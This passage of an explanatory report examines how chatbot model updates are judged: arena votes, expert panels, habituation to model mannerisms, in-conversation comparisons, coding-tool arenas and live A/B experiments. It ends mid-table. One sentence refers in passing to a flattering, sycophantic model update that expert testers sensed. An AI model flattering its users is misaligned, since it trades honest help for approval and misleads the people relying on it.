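Preferences also vary with language, as Moondra and colleagues found. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) grouped arena votes by the language of the question. For each pair of models, they calculated how often two different language groups, drawn at random in proportion to their size, would prefer opposite models. For the five most disputed pairs, this happened 42% to 47% of the time, usually because people who wrote in English disagreed with people who wrote in languages such as Chinese, Polish or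 Russian. For example, people who wrote in languages other than English strongly favored Gemini 2.0 Flash over Claude Opus 4 Thinking, the stronger model overall. These pairs are the extreme cases, and people who write in different languages may also ask different kinds of questions.

Khalaf and colleagues propose choosing a mix of models instead of a single winner. Their method sets the probability that a person gets each model so that the least satisfied language group does as well as possible. When they pooled all the votes without this safeguard, the method chose Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. With the safeguard, it spread the probability over four models. A developer probably wouldn't assign versions at random permanently, but it could keep both the old and new versions available. If 60% of English speakers prefer the new version and 60% of Polish speakers prefer the old one, releasing either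 version alone would disappoint most people in one group.

Individuals within groups also differ, though it is hard to say by how much. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) cites an analysis of 115 arena voters. When the analysts fitted a separate Bradley-Terry ranking for each voter, its correlation with the overall ranking averaged only 0.04. With sequential Elo ratings, which update after every vote, the correlation rose to 0.43. Real differences in taste should not depend so much on the method of calculation. Each person casts few votes on each pair of models, so much of the apparent disagreement is probably noise.

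### What experts know and what they like

In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji compared crowd workers, experts and language models as judges of answers with deliberate flaws. They found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Readers can see at once that an answer is short or badly written, but they have to know or look up the facts to notice that it is wrong.

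The researchers then asked for separate ratings of qualities such as accuracy, instead of one overall verdict. This greatly improved the judgements made by language models but did not significantly improve those made by the crowd. Separate questions may still help a panel distinguish pleasantness from usefulness, but a question about accuracy helps little if the raters cannot check it. The models that wrote the flawed answers are now old. Newer models make errors that are harder to spot, which probably makes the problem worse for lay judges.

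Arena's Expert leaderboard, introduced in November 2025, ranks models on the 5.5% of all prompts that show the most specific and demanding reasoning. Whoever asked the question still judges the answers, so an "expert" ranking does not always come from experts. Many of these people probably know their field well, but a visitor can also copy a difficult question from a textbook and vote for the more impressive answer.

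Even experts often disagree, as the 71% agreement rate in *GDPval* shows. How a developer should respond depends on whether the disagreement comes from mistakes or from taste.

If it comes from mistakes, more judges will help. Suppose that one piece of work is always truly better and that each expert independently identifies it with probability q. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

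q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

which gives a q of about 0.82. A majority of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time, and a majority of five about 96%.

If the disagreement comes from taste, q has no meaning, because neither piece of work is better for everybody. A larger panel would only measure more precisely which taste is more common among experts. Two accountants may agree that both spreadsheets are correct and still differ over whether the summary should come first. The developer's customers may side with either accountant.

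Agreement seems to be lower still on matters of style. Roongta and colleagues cite a study in which people labelled texts as "AI slop" or not, a term for writing that feels mass-produced. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Between pairs of judges, kappa ranged from −0.15 to 0.29. Agreement of 71% on a choice between two options, where chance gives 50%, is a kappa of 0.42, though the tasks were too different for an exact comparison. Kappa can also come out low when one label is much more common than the other, but a second measure less sensitive to this problem was also low, ranging from 0.12 to 0.42. Judges told to "pick the version with less slop" would therefore interpret the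 instruction differently.

A developer can separate experts' knowledge from their taste by asking them to give reasons. If an expert rejects an answer because it recommends the wrong dose of a drug, a second expert can check the claim, and a lay panel that learns of the error will probably change its vote. An objection to the answer's breezy tone can't be checked in the same way. Rewriting both answers in the same plain style before the experts see them could also reduce the influence of taste, though the editor would have to avoid changing the content.

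Expert testers can notice problems that trial users miss. Some testers sensed that something was slightly off about the manner of OpenAI's flattering update, which trial users didn't notice. People who work with model outputs every day may recognise an unhelpful habit before they can name it, and this expertise comes more from exposure to AI than from knowledge of a subject.

### Habits that appear only with repetition

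The clearest evidence that exposure trains judgement comes from a test of whether people can recognise AI writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to read 60 articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o wrote the other half from the same headlines and subheadings. The freelancers labelled each article as human or AI, rated their confidence and explained their decision. The researchers never told them which answers were right.

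| Readers | AI articles they identified | Human articles they mistook for AI | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five frequent users of AI for writing | 92.7% | 3.3% | 4.39 |
| Four people without that experience | 56.7% | 52.5% | 4.03 |

The four inexperienced readers did barely better than guessing, although they were almost as confident as the experienced ones. They took any unusual word as a sign of AI, suspected anything written in a neutral tone, and expected human writers to make fewer grammatical mistakes than AI, when in fact they make more. The experienced readers knew which words models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and recognised stock sentence patterns and vaguely optimistic endings.

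Across five such experiments covering 300 articles, the majority vote of the experienced readers was wrong only once. They did well even when the researchers had a model paraphrase its articles to disguise them. Individually they were less consistent. One identified 97% of the GPT-4o articles but only 80% of those by Claude, a model this reader had never used, and mistook 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch for AI. Russell and colleagues attribute this to the reader's reliance on vocabulary, since Claude overuses different words from GPT-4o. Three others who had never used Claude identified nearly all of its articles. Another reader identified only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a reasoning model that was new at the time.

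Much, but not all, of what people learn from one assistant therefore seems to carry over to others. A fresh rater who uses a rival product every day may recognise the mannerisms that most models share, but only regular users of the developer's own model may notice the habits peculiar to it.

The sample is very small and not random. The researchers first tested five people, found that one was almost perfect, and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. The experienced readers also used AI for tasks such as editing and copywriting, so they may have been unusually attentive readers from the start. The study shows that some heavy users have this skill, but not how many do or whether use alone produced it.

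Even so, a simple calculation shows why exposure should matter. A reader needs to see a turn of phrase at least twice to recognise it as a habit. If it appears in a share m of a model's answers, the probability of meeting it at least twice in n answers is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ − nm(1 − m)ⁿ⁻¹

For a habit that appears in one answer out of ten, this gives:

| Answers read from one model | Chance of seeing the habit at least twice |
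|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 3% |
| 6 | 11% |
| 100 | More than 99.9% |

A typical conversation in the panel of Petrova and colleagues has six answers. A regular user can easily read a hundred in a couple of weeks. The formula assumes that the habit appears independently in each answer. If it is tied to one kind of request, such as condolence letters, a panel member who never makes that request will not see it.

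*SlopBench* was designed to detect such repetition. Roongta and colleagues gave 18 models 112 everyday writing tasks, such as reporting a delay or thanking a supplier, and had each model attempt each task up to ten times. One of their measures is how often a model starts with the same five words. If p is the share of attempts that use the most common opening and N is the number of attempts, the score is essentially

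100 × (p − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

A model that opens seven out of ten attempts the same way scores 67, and one that never repeats itself scores 0. Someone who reads one attempt from each model cannot tell them apart on this measure, because even an opening that a model uses very often may seem good the first time.

However, readers can recognise a habit without disliking it. Roongta and colleagues chose the weights for their overall score themselves, and when they asked website visitors to pick the "sloppier" of two texts, the votes were too few and too noisy to confirm the ranking. They also cite research suggesting that the features distinguishing AI writing from human writing are not always the ones that make readers suspect a text. Some regular users may find a predictable opening reassuring, or stop noticing it.

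Regular users know mainly the old version, so they may have tired of its mannerisms before they discover the new one's. This could make them too favourable to the new version at first, while attachment to the old one would have the opposite effect. A fresh panel that sees one answer from each version avoids this imbalance only because it can't detect either version's habits. Showing the panel ten answers from each version to similar requests would reveal the repetition in both.

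## Comparisons made inside real conversations

Panelists who read ten answers from each version can notice repetition, but they are still judging answers to someone else's questions. A regular user has a goal, such as getting a refund from an airline, and has often explained it over several turns. The assistant may also remember earlier chats and follow standing instructions, such as "keep it short". The user later learns something about the version from the result, such as whether the airline responds to the letter it wrote.

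A model's memory is especially hard to test with strangers. Suppose a user mentioned in March that their daughter is allergic to nuts, and in June asks for a birthday cake recipe. A version that uses its memory well suggests a cake without nuts. A panel member who sees only the June question has no reason to prefer that recipe and may like an almond cake better.

Panel members also spend little time with each model. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants talked to four models at once for two minutes, then ranked them by preference and by how personalised each one felt. Petrova and colleagues sent each user message to both models because separate conversations diverge. If one model gives a short answer and the other a tutorial, people ask different follow-up questions, and the comparison is no longer fair. But the design also prevents users from seeing how the conversation would have developed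 with each model alone. If one version asks a useful clarifying question, the user's reply also has to work as a message to the other version.

### What people ask on a test site

The French government's arena, compar:IA, lets people ask anything, so visitors can bring their own goals, but Termignon and colleagues think the setting changes what people ask. Besides the short test prompts and missing confidential work already described, they report few questions from law, healthcare, internal administration and corporate decision-making. They suspect that the site's publicity encourages questions about French language and culture. Science and education account for 32% of topic labels, possibly because many schools and universities use the site.

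Personal context is also mostly absent. The site doesn't require an account, so a model cannot draw on what a visitor said last month. Before publishing the data, the operators also remove every conversation that seems to contain personal information, along with its votes. The removed conversations make up only about 5% of the total, but they probably include many in which the right answer depended on the person's circumstances.

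The models on the site can differ from the products people use. The site at first ran open-weight models without a system prompt, while proprietary models usually came with default instructions. The operators later made the setup more consistent.

Termignon and colleagues' account of the test-taking mindset is plausible, but they did not compare their visitors' prompts with those the same people send to an everyday assistant, so nobody knows how much this mindset changes the ranking.

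### A blinded choice in the middle of a chat

Scale AI's SEAL Showdown, launched in September 2025, tries to avoid that mindset by asking people to compare models while they are using a chatbot for their own purposes. Each blinded comparison is between the model the user is already talking to, called the "in-flow" model, and a rival. Both models answer with the conversation so far as context.

Scale AI lets users decline a comparison only before they see the answers, so they cannot skip one because both answers are poor. The two answers appear side by side as the models write them, and the user chooses the left one, the right one, "both good" or "both bad". The application then reveals the models' names and suggests switching to the winner. The choice has a small consequence for the user, because the conversation continues from the winning answer, or from the in-flow model's answer after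 a tie.

The in-flow model may have an advantage even with its name hidden. Scale AI allows for this by adding two terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, which can be written as

P(left wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + c + δf)))

Here a and b are the strengths of the left and right models, and c is any general advantage of the left position. The value of f is 1 if the left model is in-flow and −1 if the right one is, so δ measures the in-flow advantage.

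Scale AI does not report its estimate of δ, which would help developers estimate how much people in the middle of using a model favour it when they can't see its name. Arena later found that models benefit when the same company's models wrote the earlier replies, which suggests that δ is positive.

Even a published δ could have several causes. Habit could contribute to it, but a model may also be better at following up on its own earlier replies, and people may choose a model that suits the kind of question they ask.

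A developer could learn more by randomly choosing which version starts each conversation. In an invented example, the new version wins 47% of blinded comparisons when the old one is in-flow and 57% when the new one is. The log-odds are −0.12 and 0.28. Half their sum is 0.08, so the new version would win about 52% without any in-flow advantage. Half their difference is 0.20, which is the in-flow advantage. This advantage mostly reflects continuity, because random assignment removes selection, and habit built up over months favours the old version whichever one starts the conversation, lowering both percentages.

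### The people who vote on Showdown

Showdown's voters come from Scale AI's network of contributors, whom the company engages for data work, so they are not a sample of the public. Gu (2025) explains in *Introducing SEAL Showdown* that the application gives them free access to leading models for everyday use. Voting is optional, and Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) quotes Gu as saying it is unpaid. The contributors' median age is 31, and 89% have a college education. Many have probably judged AI answers for money, which may have taught them to notice faults that other users miss, or to prefer answers that look thorough.

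Showdown users may have little attachment to any one model, because they can switch freely when they dislike one. A person who has paid for one assistant for a year and filled its memory with personal details has more reason to stay. Showdown also accesses the models through APIs, so memories and settings from ChatGPT or another product do not carry over. Its comparisons therefore reflect a user's own goal and earlier turns, but provide little evidence about long-term personalisation.

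A natural setting also doesn't guarantee demanding questions. Most Showdown prompts are conversational, with coding making up 12.4% and reasoning 4.0%. Most need no more than a high-school or undergraduate education to answer. Versions of Claude with extended thinking beat those without it on difficult prompts, but such prompts were too rare to raise their overall rank.

In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 100,000 Showdown comparisons and found that users' preferences differed by profession, even after controlling for the prompt's broad topic. On coding tasks, software engineers rated the Claude 4.5 models higher than people in other jobs did. The statistical test shows that a difference exists but not that it is large.

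Part of the difference probably comes from what people ask. Within their own fields, 61% of medical professionals' prompts and 51% of legal professionals' prompts were highly difficult. Doctors and nurses asked relatively often about surgery and severe psychiatric disorders, while other people asked about exercise and sleep. If a developer recruits laypeople to decide which version answers medical questions better, those laypeople will mostly compare answers about exercise and sleep. A panel of doctors would avoid this problem, even if none of them had used the product before.

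Scale AI also has a commercial interest in how developers evaluate models, because it sells them data and evaluation services. It promises not to sell or share preference data similar to the data behind its live ranking until they are at least 60 days old. The delay makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the current ranking, but tastes in response length and formatting probably last longer than 60 days.

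### Style bias in people's own conversations

Showdown's results suggest that needing an answer doesn't make people care less about its presentation. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. If position on the screen makes little difference, these figures describe the same contests from each side, so the remaining 13% or so were ties, and the longer answer won about 77% of the contests that weren't tied.

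Some long answers deserved to win, but users also preferred richer formatting even after Scale AI controlled for length and the models' general strength. Adjusting for length alone moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Comparisons made in real conversations therefore still need style control, even though the judges have a use for the answers.

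Slower answers also did better, though Termignon and colleagues had expected delays to count against a model. Scale AI suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of careful thought, but accepts that something unmeasured could explain the link. For example, slow models may give better answers in ways that length and formatting don't capture.

### GPT-5 in two settings

After Scale AI added GPT-5 to Showdown, users ranked it far lower than its results on capability tests would suggest. In November 2025 this gave the company a chance to check whether the natural setting had affected the ranking.

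Two different models are called GPT-5. GPT-5 Chat, which OpenAI describes as the non-reasoning model in ChatGPT, tied for first among 22 entries after adjustment for style. The reasoning model, called just GPT-5, came 14th at its lowest reasoning effort, 19th at medium and joint last at the highest. A claim that "users dislike GPT-5" could therefore be true of only one of them.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* post on the result considers whether in-flow comparisons had put the reasoning model at a disadvantage. To find out, the company asked human annotators to write prompts for the express purpose of revealing differences between GPT-5 and 12 other entries. This is much closer to an ordinary panel task. GPT-5 still lost to 11 of the 12. Some of the results, with ties left out, were:

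| Opponent | GPT-5's win rate | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 26% | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31% | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 78 |
| o3 | 45% | 69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46% | 78 |
| o4-mini | 53% | 55 |

Scale AI reports 846 comparisons in total, but the counts it lists for the 12 opponents add up to 918. Based on the per-opponent counts, GPT-5 won about 35% overall. With roughly 80 comparisons per opponent, the margin of error for each is about ±10 percentage points. GPT-5 could therefore have been evenly matched with o3, Llama 4 Maverick and o4-mini, but its heavier defeats are unlikely to be due to chance.

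In this case the setting changed little, and a developer who had used only the set task would have reached the same conclusion. But this is only one model, and it was far behind. If a change of setting shifted the vote by five points, a version with 35% support would still lose, but one with 52% could lose its lead. The two settings were also similar, since both used short chats and people working with Scale AI.

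Neither setting included much of the work OpenAI had optimised the reasoning model for, such as long programming tasks carried out by an AI agent. The model ranked no higher on coding prompts in Showdown, but coding questions in a chat window are a poor test of how it would handle a day's work on a large program.

### Comparisons inside coding tools

Programmers offer a better test of ecological validity because the comparison can be built into the tool they work in. For *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code that shows programmers two suggested continuations as they type, one above the other, from unnamed models. Pressing Tab accepts the top suggestion, and Shift+Tab accepts the bottom one. The accepted code goes straight into the program, so a vote is also a decision about the programmer's own work.

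Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models. Their tasks differed from those in Chatbot Arena. Every request in the editor came with existing code, and most asked the model to fill a gap in it. In Chatbot Arena, only 40% of coding requests included any code, and 2.6% asked the model to fill a gap. One in twenty editor requests exceeded about 18,000 characters, while the same share of Chatbot Arena coding requests exceeded 7,800.

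Chi and colleagues compared their ranking with others using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking, 0.48 with its general ranking and 0.1 or lower with most automated tests. People judging in a different setting therefore predicted programmers' choices better than most automated tests did. With at most ten models, though, the true correlation with the coding ranking could be anywhere from near zero to 0.9.

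The type of work seemed to affect the models' win rates more than the programming language did. Between ordinary web and server programming and puzzle-like algorithm problems, 31% of head-to-head win rates changed by more than about 17 percentage points, compared with only 7% between Python and other languages. Some of this contrast may be noise, because algorithm problems were a small part of the data and small samples produce more large swings. Still, a panel that solves interview-style puzzles could easily choose the wrong version for working programmers.

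Chi and colleagues held back the faster suggestion until both were ready, so that speed would not influence the choice. The coding company Cognition lets speed count in its editor, Windsurf. Its *Wave 14* (2026) describes a design in which two AI agents with hidden names work on the same request, and users can vote for the first to finish if its work is good enough, without waiting for the other. Both agents have access to the user's own code and tools. Cognition argues that public arenas instead give models a "blank slate."

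Speed often decided the vote. After 40,000 votes in a week, Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard* reported that the small, fast Gemini 3 Flash had beaten Gemini 3 Pro and that GPT-5.2 did better with low reasoning effort than with medium. On Showdown, by contrast, slower answers had an advantage. Delays add up for a programmer who makes dozens of requests a day, while someone who asks a single question may see a pause as a sign of effort. A panel cannot detect either reaction if its software hides differences in speed.

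The Windsurf results call for some caution. Cognition's own fast model, SWE-1.5, beat Claude Haiku 4.5, and the company acknowledges that this looks self-serving. Regular users may also recognise an unusually fast model, which can undermine blinding. The arena's models were free to use during the first week, which may have attracted people who wanted to experiment.

Haiku's surprising first-week lead over GPT-5.2 also nearly disappeared. The final standings, in Devin's *Arena Leaderboard* (2026), put Haiku at 1,015 points and GPT-5.2 at 1,011. Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model, came first with 1,098. Speed helped some weaker models, but it did not outweigh quality among the highest-ranked models.

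People who compare models on real work may not be habituated to them. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, collected star ratings from people using OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, for their own tasks. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, yet users preferred Sonnet on four of seven kinds of task. These ratings had high ecological validity, but only about 5% of sessions received one, and only 13% of users rated more than one session.

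### When a better version makes the team worse

Regular users also learn when to trust a version, and an update can make that knowledge harmful. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a system that predicts which patients will return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learnt to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients, where the doctor still trusts it.

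The researchers tested this with an online game in which workers decided whether objects were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Workers could also have the correct answer computed for them, but this earned nothing. Marvin's errors followed a simple rule, such as misjudging blue squares, so workers could learn when to reject the advice.

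Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Teams did better than they would have with the old version when the update only removed errors, but worse when it also added new ones, because workers then had to learn a new rule.

Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility as

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

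Suppose the old version is right on 80 objects out of 100. The new one is right on 72 of those 80 and on 13 of the other 20, making 85 in all. Its compatibility is 72/80, or 90%. With the game's payments, a worker who knows the old version's errors perfectly would earn:

| Situation | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|
| Old version | 80 × $0.04 = $3.20 |
| New version, with habits from the old one | 72 × $0.04 − 8 × $0.16 = $1.60 |
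| New version, once the worker has learnt its errors | 85 × $0.04 = $3.40 |

Just eight new errors halve the worker's earnings until the worker adapts. This is a loss of fit, in the sense used earlier, and practice can reverse it. A fresh rater with time to learn either version would be right to prefer the new one, and a regular user would also be right that it had made this week's work worse.

Real errors are seldom as easy to describe as "blue squares", so chatbot users probably have a rougher idea of when to trust a version and may take longer to revise that idea. Ordinary training does nothing to preserve what the old version got right. When Bansal and colleagues retrained simple prediction programs on more data, for tasks such as predicting deaths in hospital, average compatibility with the old versions ranged from 40% to 76%.

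The researchers therefore added a penalty for new errors:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases that the old version got right

A larger λ makes training favour compatibility. Up to a point, raising it made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy. Before release, a chatbot developer could at least measure compatibility by taking saved requests that the old version handled well and counting how many the new version also handles well. A panel asked only which version is better overall would not reveal which requests the new version handles worse.

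### Prompts written for the old version

Habits can also hide an improvement. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,893 people tried to reproduce a target picture by describing it to an image model, with at least ten attempts each. The researchers randomly assigned them to the older DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a language model that silently rewrote their prompts. Participants did not know which they had. A program scored how closely each result matched the target.

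People with DALL-E 3 got closer matches, and their prompts were 24% longer. To find out how much the longer prompts had contributed, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts again on DALL-E 3. They could then divide the total gain into two parts:

total gain = gain from the model + gain from changed prompts

0.0164 ≈ 0.0084 + 0.0079

The model alone accounted for about half of the improvement. The other half came from prompts people wrote while seeing what DALL-E 3 could do. Those prompts brought no detectable benefit on DALL-E 2, so participants had not simply become better at describing pictures. The split is uncertain because the gain from prompts could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to almost twice the estimate.

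In Showdown and Windsurf, as in panels that use saved prompts, a competing model may have to answer a request that somebody wrote with another model in mind. A vote on that single answer measures roughly the gain from the model itself and misses most of what the user would gain by adapting to it. A new version that can follow detailed instructions may win only narrowly if regular users still send it the brief requests that suited the old one.

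A fresh panel may not solve this, since its members may bring prompting habits from another assistant. They need time to try each version several times on the same kind of task and see what works. Participants in the image experiment adapted within 25 minutes, but they had no saved prompts to revise and could compare every result with a target. Someone who uses an assistant to draft contracts may take weeks to discover that a new version handles a longer brief better.

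A developer also cannot assume that software will adapt users' prompts to a new model version. Jahani and colleagues found that DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 shrank by 58% when a language model rewrote participants' prompts, because the rewriting often added unwanted details or changed the meaning. Participants wanted a particular picture, but the rewriting was meant to produce a generally better one. The study covered only one upgrade of one kind of model, and today's models may rewrite prompts more faithfully. But the same conflict can arise whenever a developer adjusts regular users' requests to suit a new version without knowing what those users want.

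## Live experiments on a platform's own users

In a live experiment, each user gets one version and keeps it, so the results can reflect some of what people gain or lose by working with that version for weeks. Users given the new version are the treatment group, and those left on the old one are the control group. Holidays, press coverage and rivals' launches affect both groups, so a difference between them that is larger than chance would explain should come from the version.

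Random assignment gives the two groups similar histories, but most people in both are used to the old version, and only the treatment group has lost it. The result therefore includes the exposure effect E from the earlier equation, along with lasting value V and style pull S. E changes as people adjust, so the result can depend on which week the developer measures it.

### Novelty, change aversion and learning

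Microsoft once replaced the Outlook.com button on its msn.com homepage with one that opened the Mail app. Sadeghi and colleagues report that clicks on the button rose by 28% and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%, but the button's advantage shrank rapidly from day to day. They classify this as a novelty effect, although their explanation is closer to habit. People clicked because they expected their usual webmail, some also tried the neighbouring button, and they stopped once they had learnt what the new button did. Results from the first days alone could have suggested that users liked the change when they were confused by it. Microsoft ended the experiment early to avoid annoying them.

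People often misread usage figures this way. In another Microsoft experiment, a bug gave users a blank page, and page views rose sharply because people kept reloading it. A chatbot user who has to rephrase a request also sends more messages.

*A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a plainer novelty effect. Microsoft's Edge browser showed some users a one-time tip suggesting they add a favourite site to the new-tab page. Over four weeks, clicks on favourite sites rose by 2.07%, but the team detected no effect when it looked only at visits after the one with the tip.

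Change aversion works in the opposite direction. Sedley and Müller (2013), in *Minimizing Change Aversion for the Google Drive Launch*, note that first-time users cannot have it. Sedley, in *Change aversion*, links it to advanced users suddenly becoming novices. When Google Drive began to replace the Google Docs List in 2012, Google planned to warn users in advance, explain the benefits and let people switch between the two designs. Surveys of random samples of users showed a much better reception than for earlier redesigns without such preparation. Those redesigns differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't show that the preparation caused the better reception. If it did, users' reaction to a new model on launch day depends partly on how the developer announces it, which an unannounced live experiment doesn't test.

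Approval can also grow for reasons largely unrelated to the user's habits. Dmitriev and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that improves as it gathers data about each person. A chatbot version that starts without the old version's memories of a user would look worse at first for the same reason. Giving it those memories before the experiment would make the comparison fairer.

### Separating learning from the calendar

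The simplest way to look for such changes is to plot the gap between the groups over time. But the plot can be noisy, and a developer needs to know whether a trend is larger than chance. Sadeghi and colleagues use a method called difference-in-differences, which needs only the data from an ordinary live experiment. They model the average result in period t as

old version: C_t = α + β_t

new version: T_t = α + β_t + τ + δ_t

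α is the usual level of the measure, β_t is the effect of period t on all users, and τ is the new version's effect in the first period. δ_t is user learning, the change in the new version's effect since the first period, so δ_1 is zero.

Suppose a developer records the percentage of conversations that existing users rate as helpful. The numbers are invented.

| Week | Old version | New version | Gap |
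|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 64 | −6 |
| 2 | 71 | 67 | −4 |
| 3 | 69 | 67 | −2 |
| 4 | 68 | 67 | −1 |

The developer first takes the change within the new version's group, 67 − 64 = 3. Subtracting one week from another within a group removes α and τ. Next comes the change in the old version's group, 68 − 70 = −2, which reflects only what happened to everyone, such as harder work in an exam season. The estimate of learning is the difference between the two changes:

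δ_4 = (T_4 − T_1) − (C_4 − C_1) = 3 − (−2) = 5

The new version's effect improved by 5 points, although its own ratings rose by only 3. The average gap over the four weeks is −3.25. A developer who reported only that average might reject a version whose disadvantage had almost disappeared.

The eventual effect is τ plus the level at which δ settles. Sadeghi and colleagues estimate that level by fitting an exponential curve, which changes quickly at first and then flattens. If learning in the example stopped at 5 points, the old version would keep a 1-point lead. If it reached 8, the new version would win by 2. Four weeks of data may not be enough to tell these outcomes apart, and the estimate depends on people continuing to adjust as they did at first.

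The method also counts the effect of any other influence as learning if that influence changes over time and affects the two versions differently. For example, if the new version is particularly bad at essay questions, an exam season will widen the gap even if nobody's habits change. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but think it rarely causes large distortions.

In one of their examples, a Microsoft application showed about 300,000 people a special page on first launch after an update, while a similar number saw the regular page with a small notice. In the first three days, views of the regular page were 5.07% lower in the group shown the special page, but by the third week the difference was no longer significant. The method detected strong "learning" in the first week, but much of the early drop probably required no change in anyone's behaviour, because the special page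 appeared only once and replaced a regular page.

### Same version, different histories

Google's method isolates exposure more directly, by comparing people who use the same version at the same time but have different histories with it. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) developed it in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* to measure how people's willingness to click on search ads changes over months. They found that small fluctuations in a new design's immediate effect could hide these slower changes and were basically impossible to remove by modeling.

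One form of the method adds a "post-period", in which everyone gets the same version after months of one group using version A and another using version B. Any difference that remains beyond chance must come from what the groups experienced earlier. But the developer learns nothing about the effects of exposure until the experiment ends.

Google therefore added a way to follow the change as it happens. One group keeps version B throughout. Each day, the company also gives B to a new random selection of people from a large pool who otherwise have A. If L_t is the average result on day t for people who have had B all along, and D_t is the average for people who have it only that day, then

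effect of exposure = L_t − D_t

Both groups are using B on the same day, so neither the quality of B nor the day itself can explain the difference.

In ten such comparisons, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level after Google changed the number or ranking of ads. The results contributed to Google's decision to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) attribute the changes in clicking mainly to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked. These users had learnt something true about the product. A panel of people new to Google's ads would not have known it, and so would have missed the effect.

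A chatbot developer could use the same design. Suppose that on day 50, people who have had the new version throughout rate 72% of conversations as helpful, while regular users of the old version who get the new one for that day only rate 66% as helpful. The six-point difference comes from longer exposure to the new version. It could combine recovered skill, fading change aversion and an acquired taste for the new version's manner, so the developer would still need the tests described earlier to separate distortion from learning and fit.

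Daily reassignment is harder to justify for a chatbot than for ads. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) recommends considering it only where a degraded user experience is not a concern. Someone in the middle of a long project would probably notice if the assistant's manner changed one day and changed back the next. A post-period causes less disruption. Many chatbot users log in, which makes it easier to keep them in the same group. Google identified people by browser cookies, and those who delete their cookies can end up in a different group.

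The Google design can also require many more users. Sadeghi and colleagues analyse the staggered form mentioned earlier, extended to a series of groups. With n users, k groups, variance σ² in each person's results and correlation ρ between one person's results in two periods, the variances of the two estimates of learning are

difference-in-differences: 8(1 − ρ)σ² / n

staggered groups: 2kσ² / n

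With 15 groups and a correlation of 0.5, these variances are 4σ²/n and 30σ²/n, so the staggered design needs 7.5 times as many people for the same precision. Following the same people over time improves precision because much of the variation between individuals cancels out.

That advantage can reverse when users join an experiment gradually. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods in 100 simulations with staggered arrivals. The 95% confidence interval averaged 1.08 wide for difference-in-differences, which used only people present from the start, and 0.76 for Google's method. Simionato and colleagues reduced the average width to 0.38 by comparing every available pair of early and late arrivals and giving more weight to the more precise comparisons.

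### When dissatisfied users leave

Even with random assignment, a version can change who remains in the experiment. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 people. A month later, 900 still use the old version and 800 the new one, and those who remain send ten messages a day in both groups. Usage per active user is identical, but the old version gets 9,000 messages a day and the new one 8,000. Ratings can be even more misleading, because they may rise when the least satisfied people leave.

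Simionato and colleagues therefore estimate total future use as

remaining value = sum over future days of (use per active user × share still active)

Researchers tested the method on two weeks of click records from 41,768 people, adding an invented feature that increased clicks at first but also drove people away. An ordinary analysis of the first week showed a gain of 0.32, and the estimated long-term effect on people who stayed was near zero (0.02). Once the calculation included departures, the effect on remaining value was −0.70. Because the researchers added the departures themselves, the simulation shows that the method can detect such harm but doesn't show how often it occurs.

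For a chatbot, the calculation corrects one error by counting a user who leaves as a loss, but it would still reward a version that made people return without doing them much good. Here too, what users "want" can differ from what they "like."

### New and existing users

Many developers would look for habit by splitting the results of a live experiment into new and existing users. If newcomers dislike the new version as much as existing users do, change aversion is unlikely to be the main reason, because newcomers aren't used to the old version. A difference between the groups is much harder to interpret.

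Suppose the new version raises the share of helpful conversations by 4 points for quick questions and lowers it by 6 points for long documents. Both effects are the same for everyone, but existing users bring more long documents.

| Group | Quick questions | Long documents | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
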